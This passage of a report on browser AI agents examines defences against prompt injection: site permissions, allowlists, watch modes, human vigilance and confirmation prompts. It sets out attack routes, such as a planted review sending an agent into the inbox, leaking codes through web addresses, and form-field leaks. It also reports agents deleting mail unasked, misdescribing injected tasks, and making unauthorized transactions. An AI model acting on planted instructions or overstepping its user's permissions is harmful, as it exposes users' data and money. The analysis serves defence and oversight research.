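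The agent could leak information in the web addresses it opens, so code restricts addresses written by the model to ones already known and public. The gate also checks when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself. Parker adds that the design sorts the agent's other tools into reading and writing in the same way, and checks that each use suits the task.

The design avoids the main complaint about category lists, since nobody has to decide in advance whether email is sensitive. Its weak point is judging which sites are relevant. The University of Washington researchers noted that Google hadn't made clear how it determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input. Relevance is easier to judge when the request is narrow. But if the user asks the agent to "sort out my printer order", the inbox may be relevant, because the receipt is there. Writable sites can also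 be public, so an agent allowed to type on a shop's pages might be able to post the user's details in a review, where the attacker can read them.

Google hasn't shown that the full design is running. When Parker described it in December 2025, he said the first release used a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set, without the separate limit on reading. In the University of Washington tests a few weeks later, Gemini read frames from other sites, which fits that account. In a copy of Chromium's code from June 2026, the setting that makes the browser confirm visits to new origins was off by default, while the one that makes it ask before entering sensitive sites was on. Google can change both settings remotely, so a particular user's settings may differ from these defaults. Google tells users on its help page that the agent keeps to websites relevant to the task, but it doesn't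 appear to have announced that the read-only set is in use.

### Permission for each site

Per-site permission lets the user, who knows what the task is, judge whether each site is relevant to it. If a hijacked agent asks to open the mail site while comparing printers, an attentive user has a good chance of noticing the hijack before the agent sees any messages.

The protection weakens when the user makes a permission permanent. Someone who lets an agent draft email replies every morning will soon choose to always allow the mail site. If they later ask the agent to compare printers and the planted review sends it to the inbox, the agent can enter without asking, because the permission covers the site whatever the task.

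Claude offers "Always allow actions on this site", which Anthropic recommends only for sites the user completely trusts. Even then, Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Sending a message isn't among those exceptions, though automatic review may still stop it. Users can review approved sites and revoke their permissions in the extension's settings.

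An older version of Claude's side panel sets site permissions for each task. In its manual mode, Claude lists the websites it plans to use, and the user approves the list before work begins. Claude then has to ask before using any other site. For the printer comparison, Claude would list some shops before reading the review. The panel that now runs by default on most plans doesn't produce such a list. It relies on automatic review by default and asks before each action in manual mode. Users have therefore lost a convenient way to settle the list of sites once at the start and then leave the agent alone.

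### Employer allowlists

Companies can set limits that their staff can't lift. In OpenAI's business product, an administrator can block all sites by default and allow only approved ones, according to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*. Each site can have its own rules for uploading and downloading files. If two rules conflict, the one that blocks applies. The administrator can also forbid permanent permissions, or make an approval last only while the agent responds to a single message, so a mail permission given in the morning would no longer apply in the afternoon.

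Anthropic also offers allowlists and blocklists, and recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it later. Its default is much looser, since on the Team plan the extension is on from the start and an owner has to create the list. Only organisations that have enabled Anthropic's health-privacy settings start with every site blocked, once an owner has turned the extension on.

Morales's *Managing Comet Assistant permissions* says that an administrator can give the assistant full control on a domain, let it read without acting, or block it. The read-only option resembles Chrome's read-only set, except that the administrator chooses the sites in advance for every task. Settings for individual domains override the general one, so if a company turns the assistant off in the general setting after an incident, it will keep working on any domain where someone earlier granted it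 control. An administrator who doesn't know this could think the risk was gone.

Allowlists work best when the job is narrow. *Building Browser Agents* describes an agent that only enters data into particular forms and can't leave the site that hosts them. It also describes a research agent that can visit only approved sites, such as LinkedIn and public news sites, and can't use buttons labelled with words like "send", "post" or "delete". The button restriction is useful because LinkedIn is full of text by strangers, but it wouldn't block a button with an unexpected label.

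This delays employees, because anyone who needs Comet on a restricted site has to send their administrator the address and an explanation of the task. Perplexity says it can't override the company's settings. Making a request is reasonable for a tool the employee will use every day but excessive for checking one printer at an unfamiliar shop. People at home have no administrator, and they often use an agent because they don't yet know which shops to visit.

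The approved sites also tend to hold the valuable data. A company that wants help with its work will allow the agent into its mail, its customer records and perhaps its code, and block the rest of the web. This keeps the agent away from the printer review, but a stranger can still put text in front of it by emailing an employee.

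## Watch modes and the limits of human vigilance

A user who lets an agent work in their inbox can still protect the account by watching the screen and stopping the agent if it does something strange. To keep users watching, OpenAI gave Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas a watch mode, which paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user left its tab.

Nearly everyone would stop an agent they saw forwarding their private mail to a stranger. But critics of watch modes doubt that people will still be paying attention after watching an agent behave properly fifty times, or that they'll understand what is happening in the few seconds before the harm is done.

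### How the pause works

For watch mode to work, the product has to recognise when the agent is on a sensitive site and then keep checking that the user is present. OpenAI (2025) listed watch mode as a defence against both prompt injection and the model's own mistakes when it gave Operator a newer model in May 2025, but it called Operator's screen monitor the primary defence against injection.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes watch mode in the most detail. The mode started when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Keeping the mode on after the agent leaves the inbox makes sense because a hijacked agent can read a message on one site and leak it on another, as Atlas and Comet did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.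 The system card gives test results for the model's training and its confirmation requests, but none for watch mode.

| Product | Where watch mode applied | What the user had to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Email and financial sites | Supervise the agent closely | Closed |
| ChatGPT agent | Sensitive contexts, such as a signed-in email or bank account | Stay active and remain in the conversation | Withdrawn |
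| Atlas | Certain sensitive sites, such as financial institutions | Keep the agent's tab active | Closed |
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | OpenAI's help page describes no watch mode | Answer when the agent asks for something | Available |

Willison tried Atlas's watch mode the day after the browser launched. He had the agent work on GitHub and on an online banking site, then switched to another application. The agent kept navigating on both sites.

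Willison concluded that neither site seemed to trigger watch mode. The result for GitHub is less surprising than the result for the bank, because OpenAI hadn't named code-hosting sites among the sensitive ones. Atlas may have failed to recognise the bank as a sensitive site, or it may have recognised it but checked only which browser tab was active, which doesn't change when the user opens another program. That would be a serious weakness too, since the agent would carry on even if a spreadsheet covered the whole browser. The first explanation seems more likely, because Stuckey had said that Atlas also alerts the user to a sensitive site, and Willison didn't mention seeing an alert.

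A test of two sites can't show how many others Atlas missed, and nobody can repeat it now that OpenAI has closed Atlas. Willison thought watch mode was reasonable in theory and compared it to a driver-assisted car that requires hands on the wheel, but he wanted to see it working before he counted it as a meaningful protection.

### An open tab doesn't show attention

A browser can detect which tab is active and whether someone has recently moved the mouse, but not whether the user is reading. The user can leave the agent's tab open on one monitor while working on another or looking at their phone.

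ChatGPT agent's inactivity check was stricter, but it could be wrong about whether a user was attentive. A careful observer has little reason to touch the mouse while the agent works, and a bored one may scroll without paying attention.

Even purposeful activity doesn't guarantee good supervision. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, even though how often they found defects varied substantially. A product that measured their activity would have rated their supervision as good.

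### Some actions are over before the user sees them

A user watching the agent usually sees an action only after the agent has clicked, because that is when the page changes. This delay matters little when the agent orders a printer through a cart, an address form and a final review page. The user has several chances to notice that it is the wrong printer, and can often cancel the order afterwards.

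Data theft can be much faster. Suppose the user asks the agent to draft replies to email, and a stranger's message contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, opening another message that contains a password reset code and then a web address with the code written into it. By the time the user sees an unfamiliar page load, the attacker's server has received the code, so pausing the agent doesn't get it back.

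The user could have noticed when the agent opened the message containing the code. But an agent that drafts replies opens messages all the time, so that step looks normal unless the user knows what each message contains. Watch mode therefore protects people better from slow, visible, reversible actions than from quick leaks.

The planted text may also alert the user to the attack. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of test attacks that appear on the agent's screen, assumes that nobody is supervising, but acknowledges that real users may see a malicious message and intervene. Its success rates may therefore overstate the danger when a user is watching. It also recommends research into attacks that agents can see but people can't, which would give a watching user no such warning.

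People also often ignore text that is plainly visible. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people to do web tasks themselves on altered pages. In one version, a privacy policy contained malicious commands and claimed a right to collect sensitive data that the task didn't need, and 97.4% of the participants accepted it. They were not supervising an agent, but people who skip a policy when doing a task themselves are unlikely to read it when watching an agent do the task.

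### What psychologists have found about monitoring

Psychologists have studied similar problems since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in regular steps. Twelve times every half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps at once, and they had to respond. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour session.

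Most browser tasks are much shorter, so this decline probably matters little when someone watches an agent pay one bill. It matters more for a long job, such as sorting a year of receipts. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what to look for, and it happened 24 times an hour, but an agent's user may never have seen a hijack and may watch for years without one.

There is a little evidence that attention declines similarly when people use AI agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites an earlier study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in their assistant's output. Four people are too few to estimate how fast attention falls.

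Over-reliance is probably a bigger problem for browser agents than fatigue. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. People had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People apparently learned to trust the steady system and checked it less.

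Vendors want their agents to be steadily reliable, so the first condition is closer to ordinary use. But the study also gives watch mode some support, because people caught most of the faults when they had only the engines to monitor. A rule that keeps users from opening another tab removes some competing work, so it may help even though it can't make anyone pay attention.

Research on partly automated cars shows that people can watch a hazard and still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. It then approached an obstacle it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, largely because they expected the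 car to deal with it.

A browser could use a camera to check where its user is looking, as some cars do, which would probably detect people who had walked away. But the drivers who crashed would have passed that check. Their task was also easier to understand, because anyone can see that hitting a stationary car is bad, while a message opened by a hijacked agent may look like all the others.

Browser designers have one big advantage over car makers because an agent can usually wait for an hour without hurting anyone, while a car on a motorway can't stop whenever it is unsure. A supervisor who would react too slowly to a running agent can study a paused one for as long as necessary. But watch mode pauses the agent only when the user leaves, and lets it run at full speed while the user is there.

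### Experiments with people supervising agents

The study closest to the watch mode in OpenAI's Operator is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 22 people on websites with manipulative designs, such as options already ticked in the company's favour. Each participant did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator on eight others by watching recordings, which they could pause, let continue, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

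Participants avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for options ticked in advance, but only from 20% to 33% for information hidden in places few people check. Each percentage comes from about a dozen attempts or fewer, so small differences mean little. Part of the improvement may also be due to Operator, the most careful of the six agents the researchers had tested. To measure what the supervisor adds, researchers would have to compare the same agent with and without someone watching.

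The participants' behaviour is more informative than the scores. They often rejected a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. This is encouraging for watch mode, because a person who knows nothing about prompt injection can still stop an agent that seems to act oddly.

But supervisors also noticed less of the page. They reported no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. All of this would help an attacker who keeps the agent's behaviour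 close to the original task.

Manipulative designs are also easier to test than injections, since any visitor can see them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people whose agents had actually been hijacked. They gave 303 people, most of them frequent AI users, three tasks each from a set of nine. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, answering email and planning a trip, mostly through a chat window. In the email task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

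Only 8.6% of people who had seen a single warning at the start answered "yes" or "unsure". The rate was 20% with a reminder beside every response and 25% with an alert that stopped the work when the agent's output looked suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three groups, but with either set of figures, the gap between the reminder and the alert amounts to only a few people. The experiment is therefore much better evidence for adding warnings after the start than for choosing an alert over a constant reminder.

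Even in the best of these results, three in four people noticed nothing. The participants had no instructions to look for attacks, and many of them never saw the agent click through a website, so users in watch mode might do better. But the alert depended on something recognising the suspicious output. In a product, a detector would have to do this, and an attack that evaded it would produce no alert.

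Participants who said they were careful were little better at noticing attacks. Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often checked AI output, and 75.3% felt sure they could spot problems. One said he trusted the AI's logic and checked only for simple errors. Li and colleagues found that technical professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other participants, though the difference was too small to show that expertise makes people worse at noticing them.

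### Which displays help

A display can help people by showing them when to intervene. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based arrangements, but people in those arrangements weren't correspondingly better at correcting such actions once they were visible. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that the moment required a decision.

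This suggests that agreeing on a plan in advance may protect people more than asking them to react quickly. A plan offers limited protection against an attacker, because the planted instructions arrive after the user has agreed to the plan. It can still help the user notice when the agent departs from it.

Showing more detail about an agent's work doesn't necessarily improve oversight. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants, using Magentic-UI, a research agent that shows its live browser beside a written record of its steps. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Nobody attacked the agents, but people still accepted wrong results. In a task to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve completed attempts ended with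 an error.

In another task, a participant asked for one pizza and added two side dishes. The agent recorded that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Reading an agent's account of its work is quicker than watching the browser, but the account can be wrong, and a hijacked agent might well describe its actions as part of the task.

The researchers then compared three summaries of finished tasks. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The final design stated the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent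 was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it's a useful warning against judging a display by how safe its users feel.

In a browser, a list of requirements might state that the task is to compare printers and that it doesn't require email. If the agent then opened the inbox, the display could show the conflict beside the page. The user could judge that specific conflict instead of having to interpret a stream of clicks. Tang and colleagues found that, over eight short tasks, people almost always examined an action when Operator explicitly asked them to. But people who get such requests every day may start approving them out of habit.

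### What watching costs

An invented example shows how much time a user might spend watching to stop one attack. Suppose a person uses an agent on sensitive sites for tasks of five minutes each, and one task in 1,000 contains an attack that hijacks the agent. The agent then takes four steps, a few seconds apart, and the fourth does the damage. At each of the first three steps, the user has a 20% chance of noticing the problem and pausing the agent in time.

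If these chances are independent, the user stops the attack with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A thousand tasks take 83 hours to watch, so each attack stopped takes about 171 hours of watching. At $20 an hour, that time costs roughly $3,400. Watching would be worthwhile for someone who could lose their savings, but not for someone protecting a $200 printer order.

Assuming that the chances of noticing each step are independent makes watch mode look more effective than it is. A user who misses the first step because they're looking at their phone will probably miss the next two as well. If missing the first step always means missing the others, the user stops only 20% of attacks and spends about 417 hours for each one stopped. The figures are the same for a quick attack that gives the user only one chance to react.

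False alarms make the user's job harder. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an attack, and the agent does something odd but harmless, such as opening an irrelevant page, in 2% of tasks. The user then sees 20 harmless oddities for every attack and learns to ignore them. Better defences elsewhere weaken the case for watching, because if developers make attacks ten times rarer, the user has to watch ten times as long for each one and will probably become less alert.

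This calculation leaves out the agent's own mistakes, which a user who is watching can also catch. These mistakes, like the email that Operator sent to the wrong person in OpenAI's trials, may be far more common than attacks. If one task in 50 contains a mistake that would take an hour to repair, watching each task for five minutes would still take more time than it saves, but the user would at least see enough mistakes to stay alert.

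### Agents that work while the user is away

People mostly want an agent so that they can do something else. Eight of the 12 participants in Microsoft's first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work. OpenAI promoted Operator this way at launch, suggesting that someone could order a personalised mug while booking a campsite. But a person can't closely supervise two tasks at once, and someone who has to watch an agent work in an inbox for ten minutes saves effort but no time.

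OpenAI's current cloud browser can continue tasks with the user's computer closed and their phone off. OpenAI advises users to follow progress in the conversation and stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site, but they can do this only while they're watching. The cloud browser now keeps users signed in, so it can also work inside their accounts with nobody watching.

When OpenAI described watch mode for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it might revisit the requirement as it improved its other defences and learned from real use. Dropping the requirement is defensible if most people watched badly and the other defences now stop nearly all attacks. But OpenAI published no test of watch mode with ChatGPT agent, so outsiders can't tell how much protection users lost. The change also means losing the occasional user who would have noticed something wrong, and relying more on confirmations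 and automated checks.

Google still tells users to monitor its agent in Chrome, and employers could make this more realistic for their staff. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving staff between tasks to prevent fatigue, training them to recognise when their attention is slipping, and removing incentives to approve by default. It also proposes "guardian agents" that would alert someone when human oversight seems to be failing. A company might take these measures for staff who supervise agents all day, but few people will do so to pay an electricity bill at home.

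People can also supervise an agent before and after it works. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used programming agents. Besides monitoring agents in real time, the developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed it afterwards. Someone using a browser agent could likewise sign it in to only one account, agree on the steps with it and check the sent folder later. A later check can catch a wrong order before the shop ships it, but it can't take back a sent message or a stolen code.

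## Asking the user before consequential actions

When an agent asks for confirmation just before sending a message, the user can still stop the message, and has to pay attention for only a few seconds instead of a whole task. All the main browser agents ask before some steps. But an agent may fail to ask when it should, and a user who has approved many harmless requests may not read the next one.

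### What makes the agent stop

A product can let the agent's own model decide when to ask the user, have a separate detector interrupt the agent, or use ordinary code that stops a particular action every time.

Operator relied mostly on its own model to decide when to ask. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) published the agent's standing instructions, obtained by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The instructions were to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects", such as a purchase, deletion, appointment or message, and not to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart. In the printer example, Operator could search the shop and fill a cart without asking, but had to ask before placing the order.

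This rule saves the user from pointless questions, but the model has to identify the last click correctly, even after a planted review has misled it about the task. The instructions also required Operator to ask before following any instruction from an email or website, but an agent that mistakes a planted instruction for part of the user's request will have no reason to ask.

Operator's injection detector could also pause the task and ask the user whether to continue. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from its own attack sessions, and it missed one. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms are independent and equally likely on every screen, about 15% of harmless 50-screen tasks would be paused. The user then has to judge whether a page is attacking the agent, which is much harder than deciding whether to approve a purchase.

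Code can best enforce a confirmation when the browser itself carries out the step. Chrome's agent signs in with passwords saved in Google Password Manager, so the browser can withhold the password until the user agrees. A purchase is harder to detect because "place order" is an ordinary button on a page the shop designed. A browser could always ask before filling in a card number, but that wouldn't help at a shop that already has the card on file.

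### What the products ask about and what they refuse

Chrome's agent sometimes hands the last step back to the user instead of asking for permission. In Parker's example of a T-shirt order, the agent fills the cart, stops at the payment page and offers a button to take over. The user then pays on the shop's page, where they can see the real total instead of the agent's description of it. This is safer than clicking "yes" in a side panel, but it still depends on a model recognising the payment page.

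ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for the user's approval in the chat. OpenAI says it does this before actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a "financial, legal, account, or other real-world commitment", such as a booking or a payment. Asking in the chat suits an agent that works while its user is out, because the user can answer from a phone. But they may then approve a booking without looking at the booking page.

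Claude in Chrome has also used plan approval. In the older panel's manual mode, the plan lists the sites Claude will use and describes how it intends to do the task, and the user can approve the plan or ask for changes. The timing is good because the user is still at the screen and thinking about the task, but Claude hasn't encountered any planted instructions yet. In the newer panel, Claude instead asks before each action, and the user can allow the action once, allow everything on that site or refuse.

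Anthropic also lists protected actions that Claude needs explicit permission for in every mode. Besides authorizations and sensitive information, they include changing permission settings and deleting things permanently. The rule on deletion addresses the failure from the pilot, in which Claude deleted a user's email without asking. Operator and Chrome both treat sending a message as a reason to ask, but Anthropic only advises people to stay close, or switch to manual mode, when Claude sends messages in their name. Its guide also describes a mode called "Skip all approvals" in which Claude "doesn't pause to ask", which is inconsistent with requiring permission in every mode.

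Claude may not make purchases, create accounts, handle credit card data or trade investments, whatever the user says. If the ban holds, a planted review can't make Claude order a printer, even when the user would have clicked "yes" out of habit. The ban also prevents Claude from finishing a shopping task.

The ban probably isn't a hard limit throughout. The list also forbids Claude from "completing instructions from emails or web content", and no code can enforce that, because telling such instructions apart from the user's task is an unsolved problem. Anthropic's terms still make users responsible for purchases by Claude. That may just be cautious legal drafting, but it gives some reason to think purchases are possible.

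OpenAI has measured how well its models follow similar bans. Operator refused 94% of high-risk tasks, such as banking transactions, in a test set OpenAI generated. ChatGPT agent later refused high-stakes financial tasks 89% of the time, down from 98% for the version of Operator based on OpenAI's o3 model. So training alone doesn't prevent every forbidden action, even without an attacker.

Perplexity has described Comet's confirmations in several announcements. Its security team published *Mitigating Prompt Injection in Comet* on 22 October 2025. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reported that the post called injection an unsolved problem. Evoke Security's (2025) summary of the post lists user confirmation for sensitive actions as the third layer of defence, after detectors and prompts that remind the model of the user's intent.

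An update the next month added a more general request for explicit approval before Comet clicked links, filled in forms or extracted data, and Comet remembered the answer for the rest of the task, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). This lets the user decide whether Comet acts at all, but it gives little protection against injection, because the user agrees before Comet has read the review.

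Perplexity's Comet asks the user before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* reports that Perplexity compared this to the judgment of a trusted human aide. In LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update*, the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, also mentions asking permission before "transacting on your behalf".

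There is little outside evidence that Comet reliably asks for approval. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted survey of agents, hadn't seen it do so, though they may have used a version from before the update or never reached a purchase. According to Morales, companies can turn on an "Always Allow" option that lets Comet act without confirmation.

| Product | Asks before | Refuses or hands back |
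|---|---|---|
| Operator | Final steps with outside effects, such as purchases, messages and deletions | Refuses banking transactions and stock trades |
| Auto browse in Chrome | Sensitive sites, sign-in with a saved password, purchases and messages | May hand the final step to the user |
| Claude in Chrome | Permanent deletions, authorizations, sensitive information; every action in manual mode | Refuses purchases, new accounts and trades |
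| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Payments, bookings and other commitments | Leaves some final steps to the user |
| Comet | Acting on pages at all, then logins and purchases | None mentioned in its announcements |

### How often OpenAI's models asked

OpenAI has published more about this than the other vendors. For Operator, it assembled 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, each with a step where, under OpenAI's policy, the model should ask the user. Operator's recall, the share of those steps at which it asked, was 92%. OpenAI reported that the o3 version scored 94% on the same test four months later and asked before every financial transaction.

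ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% in July 2025. OpenAI said the true rate was higher because faulty scoring caused many of the failures. In the same report, the o3 version of Operator scored 92.1% instead of 94%, so a difference of two points probably means little.

In March 2026 OpenAI changed both the safeguard and the test. It had previously trained the model to follow a single policy about when to ask the user. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model that instead gets part of the policy from its instructions, so OpenAI can correct the policy quickly and developers who build their own agents can change it. The *Computer use* guide tells these developers to keep a person involved in high-impact actions. OpenAI said the change could also let ordinary users make the policy stricter, but it didn't offer them that option at the time.

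| Model | Date | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | 92% |
| Operator based on o3 | May 2025 | 100% | Not reported | 94% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

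The 2026 scores come from the revised test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) show no improvement on that test. The models ask most reliably where a mistake would do the most harm. But an agent that asks 93% of the time would still skip about 36 confirmations a year if it took ten steps a week that called for one.

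These scores also overstate the safeguard's reliability, because they measure how often a model asks during ordinary risky tasks. A model that asks before 98% of ordinary payments may ask much less often after an attacker hijacks it.

Recall also does not penalise needless questions, so a model that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.4 Thinking lists unnecessary requests for confirmation among the behaviours the company checks for separately, in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

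Recall also doesn't measure how much harm confirmations prevent. Before OpenAI added safeguards to Operator, the model made 13 troublesome errors in 100 typical tasks, and five of them were severe or hard to undo. OpenAI said confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. A confirmation only prevents a mistake if the user notices it when the agent asks.

### Leaks that happen before the final step

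A newer test, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), measures the harm more directly. OpenAI gave its models deliberately difficult tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and web applications. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted bad outcomes with and without the confirmation policy in the model's instructions.

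| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with it | GPT-6 Astra without the policy | GPT-6 Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths but its data leaks by less than two fifths. Astra made far fewer mistakes to begin with, and the policy didn't reduce its leaks, which rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, probably by chance.

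A likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious final step, when the agent presses a button, and a leak often doesn't. A web page can record what someone types into a form before they submit it. If the planted review persuades the agent that the shop needs the user's home address to check whether a printer is available, the agent may give the address away just by typing it into a box, without buying anything, sending a message or deleting anything. Under Operator's rule, filling in a form could easily count as an intermediate step.

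The same is true of opening a link that contains private text, which looks like ordinary browsing. An attacker can also spread the leak over several such steps, none of which would seem to need confirmation. To prevent leaks through links, Chrome's code limits the addresses the model can write. Claude asks before it enters potentially sensitive information, which is early enough to stop the form from leaking it if the model recognises it as sensitive. Such a rule produces many more questions, since every delivery form has fields for a name, an address and a phone number.

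OpenAI was more optimistic in 2025, when it wrote that confirmations dealt with most of the risk that the o3 version of Operator would leak private data. Its staff had reviewed nine scenarios by hand. ChatGPT agent passed all eight of the manual tests it was given. The results for Sol and Astra are stronger evidence, because OpenAI designed the tasks to expose such failures and tested each model both ways.

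### What a useful question shows

The user needs to know exactly what the agent will do in order to refuse a bad request. "Shall I complete the order?" gives them almost nothing to check. A better question would name the shop, the item, the total price, the card and the delivery address. A request to send a message would show the recipient's full address, the exact text and any attachments. Each request should also give the reason for the step, so the user can judge whether it belongs to the task.

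Operator's questions fell in between. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator drafts an email asking for a password reset, says whom the email is for and asks whether to send it, with the draft visible on the screen. In another, it says it has selected all the emails under a label and is about to delete them. That question includes the label but not how many emails will be deleted, so a user who had misfiled something important would have to look at the list to notice.

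An attacker can do more harm if the agent writes the confirmation question, because a misled agent may describe the step in the attacker's terms. OpenAI's example of a successful defence comes close to this. The user asks Operator to check their email, and a message in the inbox tells the agent to fill in a survey. Operator stops to ask, but it describes the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", although the user had asked only for the email check. A user who trusted the agent's account over their own memory might well agree.

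The browser can avoid some of this by getting the facts from a source other than the model. Just before a message is sent, ordinary code could copy the recipient and text from the mail site's fields and show them unchanged. This is harder on unfamiliar sites, where the code may not be able to identify the recipient or the total. Handing the payment page to the user is simpler, and works as long as the page belongs to a shop the user meant to buy from.

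Code can't tell from a web page why the agent is taking a step, but it can show the user's original request next to the proposed action, so the user can spot a mismatch without the agent's explanation. The approval should cover only the action shown. If the agent changes the recipient after the user approves, the browser should ask again.

A confirmation request that shows the full action takes longer to read. A user will check a two-line message before the agent sends it, but most people will read only the first paragraph of a four-page report and trust the rest.

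### Whether people read the question

Researchers have studied browser warnings for much longer than AI agents, and their results suggest that people heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users ignored about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing and about a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty site certificates, most of which appear on harmless sites. People seem to heed a warning more when it's rare and usually right.

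Repetition makes users less attentive. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Bonnie Anderson and colleagues showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. It fell more slowly when the warning's appearance varied. A confirmation that always looks the same may therefore lose some of its effect within a day's use.

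*Harder to Ignore?* (2014), by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, tested something closer to an agent's confirmations. Participants answered the same pop-up repeatedly until its text changed in a way that called for a different answer. After many repetitions, the share of people who responded to the change was about a third of what it was after only a few. Repetition caused no such drop when the design forced people to interact with the text that changed. A browser could similarly make the user type the amount or choose the recipient before rare, high-stakes steps. Requiring this for everyday messages would soon infuriate people.

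Most of the data on AI agents comes from programming. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of permission requests. A careful user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable, so this figure doesn't show that people approve without reading. Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because the right answer was always to refuse, and few testers did.

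Many people also stop wanting to be asked as they gain experience with an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They were still overseeing the agent, but seem to have preferred choosing when to step in.

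Browser agents usually ask for confirmation less often than programming agents do, so their users probably get used to the requests more slowly. This advantage doesn't apply to people who run Claude in Chrome in manual mode.

### What asking costs

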